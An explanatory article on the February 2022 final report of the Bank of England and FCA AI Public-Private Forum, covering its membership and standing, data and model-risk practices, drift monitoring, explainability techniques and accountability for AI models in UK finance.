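# The final report of the Bank of England and FCA Artificial Intelligence Public-Private Forum (February 2022)

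## What the Forum was and what standing its report has

The Artificial Intelligence Public-Private Forum (AIPPF, or the Forum) was a group of 21 experts who met between October 2020 and October 2021 to discuss how UK financial firms use artificial intelligence. The Bank of England (the Bank) and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) convened it. The Bank is the UK's central bank, and its supervisory arm, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), oversees the soundness of banks and insurers. The FCA supervises how firms treat customers and behave in markets. On 17 February 2022, the Bank and the FCA published the group's conclusions as the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Public-Private Forum final report* (2022). Its three main chapters cover data, model risk and governance, and each ends with suggestions for good practice.

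Those suggestions are advice, though many come under the words "Firms should", and a lender about to start using a new credit model could easily take them for rules. How much weight the advice deserves depends on who gave it and on what terms.

### Origins and meetings

The idea for the Forum came from Huw van Steenis, who led a review of the future of UK finance for the Bank of England. He recommended a working group of regulators and firms that would develop principles for the responsible use of machine learning and find out where old rules needed updating. In its table of replies to the review, the Bank promised only to set up a group that would further the dialogue on AI and explore whether principles and guidance could help.

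Mark Carney, then the Bank's governor, announced the plan the same day in *Enable, Empower, Ensure*, a speech at the Mansion House on 20 June (Carney, 2019). He spoke of a forum to discuss a survey of AI use and "determine an appropriate supervisory approach", which could mean that the forum itself would settle the approach. The Forum's founding document contains nothing so strong. In the final report, the Bank and the FCA mistakenly date the announcement to July 2019. Their own footnote at that point cites Carney's June speech, and the Bank of England's *DP5/22* (2022), a later discussion paper on AI, also gives June.

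The founding document, the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Public-Private Forum: Terms of Reference*, appeared in January 2020 with a call for applicants. The authorities planned for about 15 members. More than 100 people applied, and the Bank and the FCA chose 21 after taking advice from an independent senior adviser to the PRA. They gave the Forum three aims:

- to share information about the practical difficulties and risks of using AI in finance;
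- to gather views on where principles, guidance or examples of good practice could help;
- to consider whether continuing input from industry would be useful, and in what form.

Setting a standard was not among them.

The Forum met four times and held workshops between meetings, all online. The FCA's *Artificial Intelligence Public-Private Forum* page lists the meeting dates. The first meeting, on 12 October 2020, launched the Forum, and the others each covered one subject: data on 26 February 2021, model risk on 15 June 2021 and governance on 1 October 2021.

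### Who sat on it

The members' employers, as Annex III of the report lists them, fall into six groups.

| Type of employer | Members | Employers |
|---|---|---|
| Technology suppliers | 8 | Amazon Web Services (two members), Datactics, IBM UK, Microsoft UK, MindBridge AI, Truera; one member formerly at Google |
| Banks and card lenders | 5 | Capital One UK, Credit Suisse, National Australia Bank, Royal Bank of Canada, Starling Bank |
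| Insurers and asset managers | 3 | Acadian Asset Management, Aviva, Royal London |
| Payment networks | 2 | Mastercard, Visa |
| Universities and research institutes | 2 | The Alan Turing Institute, University College London |
| Credit bureaus | 1 | Experian |

The count varies slightly with the date because people changed jobs. The table counts Shameek Kundu under Truera, but according to the minutes of the first meeting, the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Public-Private Forum* (2020), Kundu attended as an employee of the bank Standard Chartered. On either date, technology suppliers were the largest group, and no member worked for a big UK high-street bank. Five public and industry bodies sent observers: the Treasury, the Information Commissioner's Office (the data protection regulator), the Office for Artificial Intelligence, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, and a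 standards board for wholesale financial markets.

No consumer organisation had a seat on the Forum. The terms of reference listed non-governmental organisations and think tanks among the sectors members could come from, but the selection criteria asked for first-hand professional experience with AI and an employer that used or developed it on a significant scale. Few consumer charities could have met those criteria in 2020. Their absence matters most where the interests of suppliers and the public differ. For instance, the members report that contracts for bought-in models usually shift responsibility from the vendor to the client, and that civil society wants technology providers to carry more of it, but the Forum had no member from civil society to argue for this. The members seem to have noticed the gap, since their conclusion asks for civil society to take part in future talks between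 regulators and industry.

### Whose views the report carries

Only two parts of the report come from the regulators: the section on establishing the Forum and the foreword, which was signed by Dave Ramsden, a deputy governor of the Bank, and Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer. The rest gives the views of the members, who took part in a personal capacity. Employees of Microsoft and Aviva helped to write the findings, but this does not mean that either company adopted them. The Bank and the FCA did not adopt them either.

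The disclaimer also states that readers should not treat the report, or the discussions behind it, as an indication of future policy, which the two authorities make through their own procedures and public consultation. The terms of reference included the same condition before the Forum had any members. The Bank still uses a similar disclaimer about members' views at the top of its *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), which record the meetings of a later public-private group.

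The Bank and the FCA were closely involved in the Forum's work and heard its arguments. Their staff served as the secretariat. The co-chairs, one from each authority, decided the final wording of the minutes and were responsible for getting the members' agreement to anything the Forum issued. In the foreword, where the regulators speak for themselves, they commit to little. They say that any intervention should be proportionate, that whether AI needs new rules is an open question, and that a discussion paper will follow.

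The law firm Simmons & Simmons read the report more boldly. Its note to clients a week after publication, *BoE and FCA Artificial Intelligence Forum Final Report* (2022), called the report helpful guidance that "reflects expectations of best practice". The firm does not specify whose expectations it means. If it means those of practitioners, the description is fair, and the Bank of England's web page for the report, *The AI Public-Private Forum* (2022), also advertises "examples of best practice". But compliance staff know "expectations" as the regulators' term for what they want supervised firms to do, and if the word is read that way, the note contradicts the disclaimer.

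One practice in the model risk chapter is keeping a complete inventory of all AI applications in use and in development. A firm can infer that a panel of practitioners picked by its own regulators thought this sound practice in 2021, and that the regulators knew it. A manager can reasonably cite that to a board that is reluctant to pay for an inventory. But the firm can't infer that it needs an inventory to comply with any rule, or that having one is enough to comply. The report also doesn't reduce duties that exist elsewhere. Data protection law still binds lenders, for example, and the terms of reference excluded data privacy from the Forum's work because the Information Commissioner's Office is responsible for it.

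### From data to the financial system

The chapters are in the order of a theory about how risk travels through four levels, each depending on the one before: the data, the model trained on them, the firm that uses the model, and the financial system as a whole. Ramsden (2020) set out this theory in *Opening remarks at the launch of the Artificial Intelligence Public Private Forum*.

The members use "model" to mean a quantitative method that turns input data into outputs such as a score or a recommendation. Model risk is the risk of loss or harm from decisions based on a model that is badly specified, badly built or wrongly used. Model risk management is a firm's process for listing, approving, validating, monitoring and retiring its models. Suppose an investment firm trains a model to recommend funds, using price data mostly from years of rising markets. The data contain too few falls, so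 the model rates risky funds too highly. The firm passes the recommendations on, its customers lose money when prices drop, and the firm faces complaints and claims. If its competitors trained their models on the same prices, their customers hold the same funds and sell at the same time. Even with good data, a badly built or carelessly used model can cause harm.

Within firms, the members rely on two existing arrangements in UK finance. The "three lines of defence" divide the work of managing risk. The first line is the business that takes the risk, which for the fund model means both the data scientists who build it and the department that sells the advice. The second is the independent risk and compliance teams, and the third is internal audit. The Senior Managers and Certification Regime, a set of UK rules, makes named senior managers personally accountable for areas of a financial firm,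 so a regulator with a question about lending, for example, knows who must answer it. AI strains both arrangements. As Ramsden told the fourth meeting, it can limit or even eliminate human judgement in key decisions, according to the Bank of England's *Minutes of the Artificial Intelligence Public-Private Forum* (2021).

Whether a problem at one firm becomes a problem for the financial system depends on speed and scale. The members compare a human investment manager, who can give poor advice to only a small number of customers over a given period, with a poor advice model, which can reach a great many retail customers in a short time. The harm to each customer may be the same, but the model's errors all point in one direction. Bad human advisers make different mistakes, some of which offset each other in the market. Thousands of customers who follow one faulty model buy or sell the same assets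 together, and the members warn that this could push prices artificially up or down for as long as the fault lasts.

That is one route to herding, the tendency of market participants to imitate one another. The members describe others in a separate box on systemic risk. Trading models that respond alike can amplify a market movement until it becomes a sudden bubble or crash. The equivalent in lending is concentration, where too many loans go to one sector, region or group of people. Gaps in shared data can have the same effect. Payments that borrowers deferred during the Covid pandemic do not show up in credit bureau records, so every lender that relies on those records may misjudge the same people.

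Interacting models are a different problem because no single model need be faulty. When one model's output becomes another's input, the goal the first is built to pursue can drive unwanted behaviour in the second. In a network, a model may become critical simply because many others depend on it. Simple components can also together produce complex behaviour that nobody designed and that is very hard to predict.

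The members give reasons here but no measurements. They cite no market disturbance caused by AI models, and they concede that researchers do not yet understand some of these risks well. Their proposals are also tentative. They ask how much weight to put on monitoring the whole system, both before and after models go into use, and doubt that a small set of metrics could give a full picture. They also want each firm to consider a model's effects outside the business area for which it was built. A firm can do this alone, but it cannot see inside its competitors' models, so most of any system-wide monitoring would have to fall to the authorities. The Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA repeated the concern in their October 2022 discussion paper, warning that models could become correlated "in subtle ways" and add to herding in times of market stress.

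### The AI that the members had in view

The members admit that AI is hard to define. They use a broad definition from the International Organization for Standardization, under which AI deals with models and systems that perform functions "generally associated with human intelligence, such as reasoning and learning". They include machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from data.

The members found that AI use in UK firms was more modest than the definition. Firms mostly used AI to improve on models they already had, and some of the new techniques were only slightly more complex than the old. Most applications were static, meaning that the model did not change until someone retrained it, whereas a dynamic model keeps learning from live data and changes its outputs as it does so. A person was usually involved at some stage, and the members saw no full-scale automation of decisions.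 Even in consumer credit, AI models supplied one input to a wider lending process.

Part of that picture remained true for some years. techUK's *New findings from BoE and FCA survey on AI adoption* (2024) reports that 75% of firms in the 2024 survey by the Bank and the FCA were using AI, up from 58% in 2022. The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk* reports that 55% of uses involved some automated decision-making, but only about one in 50 was fully autonomous. These figures are now two years old. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* still had the 75% figure as the latest available, and it mentions a new survey in progress.

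The technology has moved much further since the report came out, nine months before the release of ChatGPT. The report mentions language technology mainly as a tool for customer service and for gauging sentiment in text. By 2024 foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind generative AI, accounted for 17% of the uses that firms reported. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) describes an industry moving from classical machine learning to generative systems and to agents that act with growing autonomy. As a result, one example in the governance chapter is outdated. The members chose chatbots to illustrate a low-risk use that may need less due diligence. A chatbot of 2021 typically picked from prepared answers, whereas one built on a generative model composes its own and can give a customer wrong advice that nobody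 at the firm wrote or approved.

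## Recording data and controlling changes to a model

A lender that wants an AI model to help decide who gets a personal loan has to gather data, build and approve the model, monitor it in use, and fix or replace it when it fails. The data and model risk chapters of the Bank of England's final report, along with an annex on use cases, contain advice from the Forum's members on each step.

### Where the data came from

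The members trace many of AI's benefits and risks to the data rather than the algorithms. They define good data as data that suit a particular purpose, judged by accuracy, completeness, consistency, timeliness and representativeness. Representativeness is how closely the data used to build a model match the people it is applied to. A lender's records of past loans can be accurate and complete but unrepresentative of new applicants if the lender used to serve a different kind of customer.

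The Forum's members say firms should document the provenance of their data, meaning where the data came from, how they were obtained and what happened to them afterwards. They also suggest a template for lineage, the part of that history that follows data through the organisation. If one branch of a lender enters monthly incomes in a field meant for annual ones, a lineage record lets the lender quickly find every calculation and model that used the field.

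The Bank of England's minutes of the Forum's February 2021 meeting list "look-ahead bias" among the problems of managing data. This bias arises when a model learns from information that nobody had at the time of the decision. If a lender trains a model on each borrower's current credit file instead of the file from the day of the application, the model will perform very well in tests but worse on new applicants. The members also wanted firms to track versions of their data and code, and warned that teams sometimes build several near-identical inputs from the same raw data, which leads to errors.

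Regular audits should check how the firm uses its data and whether that use fits its business goals. At the February meeting the members also asked whether firms use enough of the data they pay for.

Data bought from outside vendors are harder to check. Credit firms supplement ordinary loan applications with "alternative" data, such as telecoms and social media records, which often come from these vendors. Some vendors scrape websites or merge several sources, so the data's origin and legal status are unclear. The members ask what people really agree to give away when they accept cookies or post on social media, and how financial firms may use it. Combining two datasets can create a privacy risk that neither had alone. A vendor may also sell only totals or averages, which can hide errors and biases in the individual records.

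Synthetic data, which an algorithm generates, help when a lender has too few real cases or wants to share data without exposing its customers. The algorithm has to reproduce the correlations found in real data, and a lender cannot check this with synthetic data alone. The members therefore want a separate process for testing models trained on synthetic data against real data. They warn that the testing may take longer than the training.

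A lender eventually finds out whether a borrower defaulted. But when a bank files a Suspicious Activity Report about possible money laundering, the authorities do not usually tell it whether the suspicion was justified. A model for detecting money laundering can therefore learn which customers the bank's staff found suspicious, but not which ones were criminals. Better record-keeping at the bank will not fix this, because the authorities hold the missing information.

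### BCBS 239 and the data card

The members wanted to build on BCBS 239, a data standard that large banks already have. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banking supervision, published it in 2013 as *Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting*. The Committee wrote it after the financial crisis that began in 2007, when many banks could not add up their exposures quickly or accurately.

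Four of the principles concern the data themselves. A bank must produce accurate figures, largely by automated means. The figures must cover all material risks across the group and be ready in time, even in a crisis. The bank must also be able to answer unexpected requests, such as one for its total lending to a list of countries on a given date. The Committee addressed the standard to systemically important banks, whose failure could endanger the financial system, and let national supervisors extend it to others. A small consumer lender may therefore fall outside it. For the banks it covers, the standard applies to their main internal risk models and to outsourced work.

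One of the two things the members find missing from BCBS 239 is representativeness, and they are right. Completeness in the standard means that a bank has counted all its material risks. But a bank can list every loan it has made and still know little about young applicants, because it lent to so few of them. This gap does no harm when the bank is adding up its existing loans, but it matters a great deal when a model learns from those loans which applicants to accept.

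The other is metadata, or information about the data, such as their source and age. The members overstate their case here, because the Basel Committee already tells banks to keep information on the characteristics of their data across the group, which it calls "metadata". It also asks for a dictionary, so that a term means the same thing in every department. But it doesn't specify what the metadata must contain or how to present them.

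A data card would record a dataset's source, content, age and limits in a short, structured document, similar to the "model cards" that some developers publish for their AI models. The members suggest a pilot in a single area, such as consumer credit, that would add a data card and a representativeness requirement to the existing BCBS 239 standards. For bought data, they prefer something like a food label to detailed regulation. The vendor would have to state the data's age, how representative they are and when it last sought permission to use them.

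A card for some bought phone-bill records might look like this. The details are invented.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Source | Monthly bill payments, from a mobile network |
| Age | January 2022 to December 2024 |
| Permission | Network last asked customers in March 2023 |
| People covered | Contract customers only; 8% are under 25 |
| Changes made | Vendor removed accounts that closed within three months |
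| Known limits | No pay-as-you-go customers |

A careful buyer would worry about the removed accounts. Many may have closed because the customer stopped paying, and those customers' records are the ones most needed to train a credit model. Leaving them out causes survivorship bias, which the members also discussed in February 2021.

The forum's members call data cards only a partial solution, because their benefits tend to come at the end of an AI project. By then a lender has paid for the data and built the model, and a gap in the data is expensive to repair. A data card would help more if the lender insisted on seeing it before signing the contract for the data.

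Even the biggest banks have found data lineage difficult. The Basel Committee's *Implementation of the Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2026), a newsletter on how banks are implementing BCBS 239, still lists it as a challenge. Old systems, scattered data and constant change make it hard to trace a figure back to its origin. The Committee says that the principles still apply and adds no new expectations.

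### Approving the model

Before using its model, the lender should enter it in its inventory of AI applications and take it through a documented sign-off process. The documentation should show what data the model uses, whether they suit its purpose, how the lender looked for bias, and what could go wrong.

The lender should also be able to show why it needs AI if a simpler technique would give similar results. According to the Bank of England's minutes of the June 2021 meeting, several members proposed building a "challenger" model with less complex techniques and comparing it with the AI model. For a loan model, the obvious challenger is logistic regression, the traditional method of credit scoring, which turns a weighted sum of an applicant's characteristics into a probability of default. The AI models in this field are mostly gradient-boosted decision trees, which are long series of small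 trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones.

The members put the gain from AI credit-card models at up to 10% in predictive power over logistic regression, "as measured by Gini impurity". That is almost certainly the wrong measure. Gini impurity describes how mixed a group is. If a share *p* of the group defaults, its impurity is 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is zero when everyone repays and reaches its maximum of 0.5 when half default. Programs that build decision trees use it to choose where to split the data. It does not normally serve to compare finished models, and logistic regression makes no use of it. Credit analysts normally report the Gini coefficient:

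Gini coefficient = 2 × AUC − 1

AUC, or "area under the curve", is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repays. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a Gini coefficient of 0, and a perfect ranking gives 1 for both. In a footnote, the members tell readers not to confuse Gini impurity with the Gini coefficient that economists use to measure inequality, but they don't mention the Gini coefficient used in finance to measure how well a model ranks borrowers.

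The claim is hard to use even with the right measure. If the old model has a Gini coefficient of 0.50, a 10% gain could mean 0.55 or, in percentage points, 0.60. The AUC would rise from 0.75 to either 0.775 or 0.80. The members cite no study or dataset, and "up to" means 10% is the best case. A lender would do better to measure the gain over its own challenger.

The Basel "use test" is a further obstacle for some banks. With their supervisor's permission, these banks use their own estimates of default to calculate how much capital they must hold. The test requires them to use those estimates in running the business too, so that a bank cannot show its supervisor a model that makes it look safer while using another for its actual decisions. The members say a bank must use the same logic and models for both purposes, yet some banks have moved to AI for credit decisions and kept older models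 for capital. The Basel rules are somewhat looser than this. They allow differences that a bank can document and justify, so a bank with two models has not necessarily broken them.

Launching a model gradually limits the damage from problems that the approval process missed. One member suggested giving a new model 1% of the traffic, then 5%, and so on. The lender also has to keep enough records to reproduce a decision if a customer later asks about it. Storage costs money, and the members could not settle which data, code and measurements to keep, or for how long. They reported that developers sometimes simplify the source code before passing it to reviewers, so the reviewers are not checking the model in use.

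### Drift and material change

Once the model is in use, conditions start to differ from those in its training data. Data drift is a change in the inputs, such as a rise in the number of young applicants. Concept drift is a change in the relation between the inputs and the outcome. For example, if energy bills go up, people with the same incomes and debts may default more often than before.

The members use the terms for drift inconsistently. In a box on drift, they call a changed relation between inputs and outcome "model drift" and reserve "concept drift" for a change in the outcome, such as a higher overall default rate. Elsewhere, "concept drift" covers any change in the statistical properties of the data. A firm that uses these terms in its own policies should pick one set of definitions, because a lender can detect data drift from applications alone but needs to know who defaulted to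 detect concept drift.

Both kinds can harm a static model. A dynamic model, which keeps learning, can adapt, but the lender is soon using a model that differs from the one it approved. Retraining a static model raises the same difficulty. A material change may send the model back through the whole approval process, which takes so long that some firms set a high threshold for "material". They could do this because no clear guidance defined the word when the members wrote.

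The members suggest that a model counts as new if its functional form changes, for instance in the number of parameters, or if its outcomes change significantly. They admit that nobody knows when many small changes add up to a material one. They compare the problem to the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle about a ship whose planks are replaced one at a time. Suppose each monthly update reverses the decision for 1% of loan applicants. No single update looks important, but after a year the model's decisions may differ for up to 12% of applicants from those of the version the lender approved. To notice this, the lender has to compare each update with the approved version as well as with last month's.

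The members recommend two documents that make the puzzle manageable, though they don't solve it. A monitoring plan sets out what the firm measures, how often, and what it will do about bad results. A change plan lists the parts of the model that may adapt, limits how much they can change, and explains how staff should document each change. The lender's change plan might allow monthly updates to the model's weights but require fresh approval for a new source of data. Reviewers should confirm that monitoring is in place when they validate the model, because their own checks, usually quarterly or annual, are too infrequent for a model that changes continually.

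### A worked example of drift

The members set no thresholds for drift and say that the right metrics depend on the use. Credit firms often use the population stability index (PSI), which the members do not mention. It compares each group's share of the training data with its share of current applicants. The formula, as du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues give it in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023), is:

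PSI = Σ (*P* − *q*) × ln(*P* / *q*)

Here *q* is a group's share of the training data, *P* is its current share, ln is the natural logarithm, and Σ is the sum over all groups.

Take an invented lender. Under-25s make up 8% of its training data but 20% of its applicants.

| Group | Training share (*q*) | Current share (*P*) | *P* − *q* | ln(*P* / *q*) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.916 | 0.110 |
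| 25 and over | 0.92 | 0.80 | −0.12 | −0.140 | 0.017 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | | | 0.127 |

The index is about 0.13. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and above 0.25 a substantial one. The lender therefore has reason to investigate, but not yet to retrain the model. It should find out whether more young people are really applying, perhaps because of an advertising campaign, or whether a new application form records ages wrongly. It should also check how many under-25s are in the training data and how well the model predicted their defaults. While it investigates, it could send borderline young applicants to a human underwriter.

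The index doesn't measure whether the model's predictions are still accurate. Suppose the model predicts that 6% of under-25s and 3% of older borrowers will default, and the lender accepts both groups at the same rate. The predicted default rate for all borrowers rises from 3.24% to 3.6% because more of them are young. If the predictions hold, the lender has riskier customers but the model is sound. If 9% of the young borrowers default instead, the overall rate is 4.2% and the model has badly underestimated their risk. The index is 0.13 in both cases because its formula doesn't use data on defaults. Lenders usually define default as three missed payments in 12 months, so it may take a year to find out whether the predictions were right.

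Real loan data show the same limit. In *CredWise* (2026), a study of AI for credit-risk assessment, researchers compared later loans with those from 2007 to 2016. The index for the share of their credit limits that borrowers were using rose from 0.10 in 2017 to 0.33 in 2018, but the researchers do not infer from this that their model had got worse. More elaborate checks also leave doubt. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) describes tests on data from the US lender LendingClub. The tests found no evidence of large concept drift but could not rule out a smaller one, partly because the model's AUC was only about 0.65 (a Gini coefficient of 0.30) and a subtle change in such a weak relation is hard to detect.

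The rule of thumb also ignores sample size. If the lender looks at only 20 applicants, four under-25s make up 20%, and chance alone would produce four or more about 7% of the time even if the true share were still 8%. With 1,000 applicants, chance would push the index above 0.004 only about once in 20 times, so 0.13 is certainly a real change. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring an unchanging population, with an alarm set at 0.2. The index raised a false alarm every day with 50 cases a day, on about 12 days with 150, and on none with 300. A single very small group can also dominate the total, as *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) points out.

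Standard statistical tests have the opposite weakness of flagging trivial changes when the sample is large enough. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of men moves from 50% to 50.5% in samples of 100,000, and a standard test rejects the hypothesis that the population is stable. They propose a measure of effect size that does not depend on sample size, and treat anything above 0.1 as practically significant. The invented lender scores 0.44, so a shift that counts as small on one scale is large on another. The lender should therefore write its measure and threshold into the monitoring plan before it sees any results.

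### When the model fails

If the loan model goes wrong, the lender can repair it while it keeps making poor decisions, or switch to another model and accept the disruption. Retraining is slow, and the new version may need approval. The members therefore suggest keeping a simple backup model that can take over in the meantime. Before launch, the firm should agree what could fail, who is responsible and what they will do. The members give the example of a model that reads customers' documents. If it breaks down, the firm needs to know whether it has enough staff to process that day's customers by hand.

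The lender's challenger model could serve as the backup, as long as someone keeps monitoring it. It will not help if the fault is in data that both models use, such as phone-bill records that have stopped arriving.

The members also found that firms do not require the retraining process to be as resilient as their other systems. Risk teams were not checking whether it ran on several machines or could withstand deliberate breakages, and some firms had run into problems as a result. A lender that cannot retrain its AI model may have to rely on the backup for much longer than planned.

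## Explaining decisions and assigning responsibility

Once the loan model is in use, a rejected applicant will want to know why, and a regulator may ask which manager is responsible. The Forum's members discuss explanations in both the model risk and governance chapters of the Bank of England's report, and they cover responsibility, bias and audit mainly in the governance chapter.

### Who needs an explanation

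Explainability is the degree to which someone can account for a model's output in a way that a given audience understands. Even developers can't easily follow how "black box" models, such as deep neural networks, turn inputs into outputs. The forum's members say that customers, data scientists and non-technical executives need such different explanations that a firm may have to produce them by separate processes. For a loan model, for example, developers need to know which inputs drive its predictions and where it goes wrong, supervisors need evidence that its decisions are reliable, and applicants need to know what counted against them and what they can do about it.

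The members want firms to tell customers when a model is making automated decisions. They doubt that customers need technical measures, but suggest telling them which data the firm used and which features mattered most. (A feature is a single input, such as income.)

Where a firm can't explain a model, the members suggest that it should at least be able to explain its safeguards against bad outcomes. How much this helps depends on the safeguard. If a lender rejects an applicant because of somebody else's debt, telling the applicant that it monitors its average default rate doesn't help. Letting the applicant correct the data and have a person review the decision would solve the problem.

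### SHAP and LIME

The forum's members describe two techniques, SHAP and LIME, for explaining decisions to developers, compliance teams and regulators. They add that no technical standard has proved better than the others and that the choice depends on the context.

SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) divides a prediction among the model's features. It uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing a payout among players according to what each contributed. For a loan model, the payout is the difference between one applicant's prediction and the average for all applicants.

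Take an invented applicant with a low income and some arrears, or missed payments. The model has only these two features.

| Features used | Predicted default |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10% |
| Income alone | 14% |
| Arrears alone | 22% |
| Both | 30% |

The effect of income depends on when it enters the calculation. Adding income first raises the prediction from 10% to 14%, or 4 points. Adding it after arrears raises the prediction from 22% to 30%, or 8 points. Income's Shapley value is the average of these two effects, 6 points. Arrears add 12 points if they come first and 16 if they come second, so their value is 14. The two values add up to 20 points, the difference between 10% and 30%.

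The averaging is necessary because low income and arrears interact. Separately they add 4 and 12 points, but together they add 20. The Shapley value splits the extra 4 points equally between them. The number of orders in which features can enter grows quickly, from two for two features to more than 3.6 million for ten, so practical software uses shortcuts or estimates.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) uses a simple model to approximate a complex one around a single case. To explain a loan decision, the software creates many slightly altered versions of the applicant's data, runs them through the loan model and fits a simple formula to the results, giving more weight to the versions closest to the original. The formula might show that, for people like this applicant, an extra £1,000 of income lowers predicted default by 0.3 points. It may be badly wrong for other kinds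 of applicant, and it can change if the analyst chooses a different definition of "close".

The 14 points for arrears describe how the model arrived at 30%. They do not show that arrears cause default, because losing a job might cause both. They do not even show that the prediction would fall to 16% without the arrears. The 14% for income alone is an average over people with and without arrears, so the model might predict 11% for someone with the same income and no arrears.

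The arrears would still get 14 points if they belonged to another customer with the same name. If income acts as a stand-in for sex or disability, the Shapley values won't reveal it. They can help a reviewer find a suspicious feature, but they can't establish that a decision was correct, fair or lawful.

### What happened when consumers saw explanations

The members offered no evidence about which explanations help customers. A later FCA research note, *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025), reported an online randomised trial with 8,860 UK adults. Each participant saw five hypothetical credit applications and decided whether to accept or challenge each outcome. The researchers warned participants that the algorithm could make errors and paid them for correct answers.

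Two of the five decisions were correct. The other three were wrong rejections, each with a different fault:

- the algorithm used a debt collection account that the applicant did not have;
- it relied only on the applicant's debt collection record and ignored an income of £180,000;
- it failed to consider relevant facts, including an income of £280,000.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of four explanations. The first listed all the data available to the algorithm, with their sources and the averages for past applicants. The second showed only the features the algorithm considered, with their importance and the direction of their effect. The third added sources and averages to those features, and the fourth also gave the exact decision rule.

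| Explanation | All five judged correctly | Wrong data spotted | Overreliance spotted | Ignored facts spotted | Confident they could challenge errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All available data | 82% | 92% | 77% | 51% | 72% |
| Important features | 79% | 94% | 71% | 40% | 78% |
| Combined | 78% | 95% | 71% | 36% | 76% |
| Combined, with rule | 75% | 93% | 59% | 31% | 76% |

The first column of results shows the average share of the five decisions that participants judged correctly. Some figures may be off by a point because of rounding.

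People who saw more of the algorithm's logic felt more confident but judged worse overall. Only 31% of those shown the rule challenged the decision that ignored relevant facts, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Belton and colleagues suggest that these participants checked whether the algorithm had followed its rule, but not whether the rule made sense. All four groups accepted the two correct decisions more than 90% of the time, so the list of data did not simply make people more suspicious.

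The result casts some doubt on the members' advice to tell customers which data the firm used and which features mattered most. That is close to the combined explanation, which did worse overall than the plain list of data. But the trial used a simple algorithm and imaginary applicants, and three decisions in five were wrong. Real customers know their own finances and may spot errors that the participants could not. Every group also received some explanation, so we can't tell from the trial whether explaining is better than saying nothing. The paper's views are not FCA policy, but its advice to test explanations on actual decisions is sound, because a lender that only asked customers whether they liked an explanation could easily choose the wrong one.

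### When to hold details back

The members see good reasons to limit what firms disclose about models that detect fraud and money laundering. If a bank tells a customer that its model flagged three transfers of £990 in one day, a criminal will know to spread the next three over a week. Details of a model's inner workings can also help attackers break into the systems around it. Some models are themselves easy to fool, and the members mention face recognition models that fail when someone changes a few carefully chosen pixels.

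These are reasons to keep details from customers and the public, but not from the bank's own reviewers or its supervisors. They are also weaker for lending, where applicants who learn that arrears counted against them will mostly respond by paying bills on time. The members suggest that attacks on credit models could create systemic risks too, but don't explain how.

### Who answers for the model

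The forum's members would divide responsibility between the centre of a firm and its business areas. A central body with a full view of the firm's AI models would set standards and provide training. Each business area would follow those standards and be accountable for its models' outputs. At a lender, a central committee might require every model to pass a bias test before launch, while the head of credit remains responsible for loan decisions. This prevents each department from inventing its own rules and keeps loan decisions with someone who understands lending.

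According to the Bank of England's minutes of the October 2021 meeting, members disagreed over whether central responsibility for AI should go to one senior manager, such as a chief AI officer, or to several, such as the chief data officer and the head of model risk management. Some doubted that firms needed a chief AI officer, because many standards, such as a duty to tell customers about automated decisions, apply with or without AI.

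The final report leaves the choice to firms and asks only for clear lines of accountability. Those are harder to draw when several people share the job. If the lender's phone-bill data prove faulty, the chief data officer can blame the reviewers who approved the model, and the head of model risk management can blame the data team. A firm that divides the role among several people should at least record who decides when those people disagree.

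Many faults begin with small choices by developers, such as which records to leave out of the training data. Several Forum members therefore favoured a "production line" in which each team signs off its own part. A firm could then trace a fault from the head of credit down to the team that made the choice. But the finished system can still fail when every part has passed inspection, so someone also has to approve the whole.

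The personal stakes are high for senior managers. As the law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains, regulators can act against one who fails to take the steps they could reasonably expect to prevent a breach or stop it continuing. For AI, the members suggest that "reasonable steps" could include:

- an ethics framework and staff training;
- documentation that allows an audit;
- suitable risk controls;
- a culture of responsibility;
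- clear oversight and reporting lines between AI teams.

Most of these describe the firm, but an investigation would examine what the manager did. Suppose the head of credit receives a report that under-25s have risen from 8% to 20% of applicants. A note that they asked how well the model predicts young borrowers' defaults, with a record of what they decided, might be evidence of reasonable steps, and would prove much more than a certificate from the firm's annual ethics course.

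Firms were still asking for clarity in 2026. HCR Law's *FCA's AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026) reports complaints that holding managers accountable for systems they don't fully understand is too burdensome, though the FCA considers it reasonable to expect managers to understand them. In July the Mills Review, which the FCA launched to study AI in retail finance, recommended that the FCA clarify how managers can show they have taken reasonable steps, according to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026).

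### Reviewers who lack the skills

The second line of defence, the independent risk and compliance teams, often lacks people who understand AI. The Forum's members warn that this makes it harder for these teams to challenge developers, who know far more about the models. The members' main remedy is training and closer work between the two groups, but they concede that this is expensive and could make the second line less independent.

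That danger is real because a reviewer who helped the developers choose the loan model's inputs will later have to judge their own choice. The members' closing advice is to strengthen contact early in development "while maintaining independent challenge", but it doesn't include a method for doing so. One method would be to have some second-line staff advise the developers and others, who weren't involved, approve the model. The approvers' pay and promotion should not depend on the business that wants to launch the model. A small lender may not have enough specialists for this and might need to hire an outside reviewer.

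The members also suggest sharing the review among specialists in data, cyber security, IT and compliance, because nobody in model risk management can be an expert in everything. This protects independence better, but if none of the teams has a data scientist, none of them can tell whether the model is sound. A single second-line function covering the whole firm could at least see all the models together, including bought-in ones.

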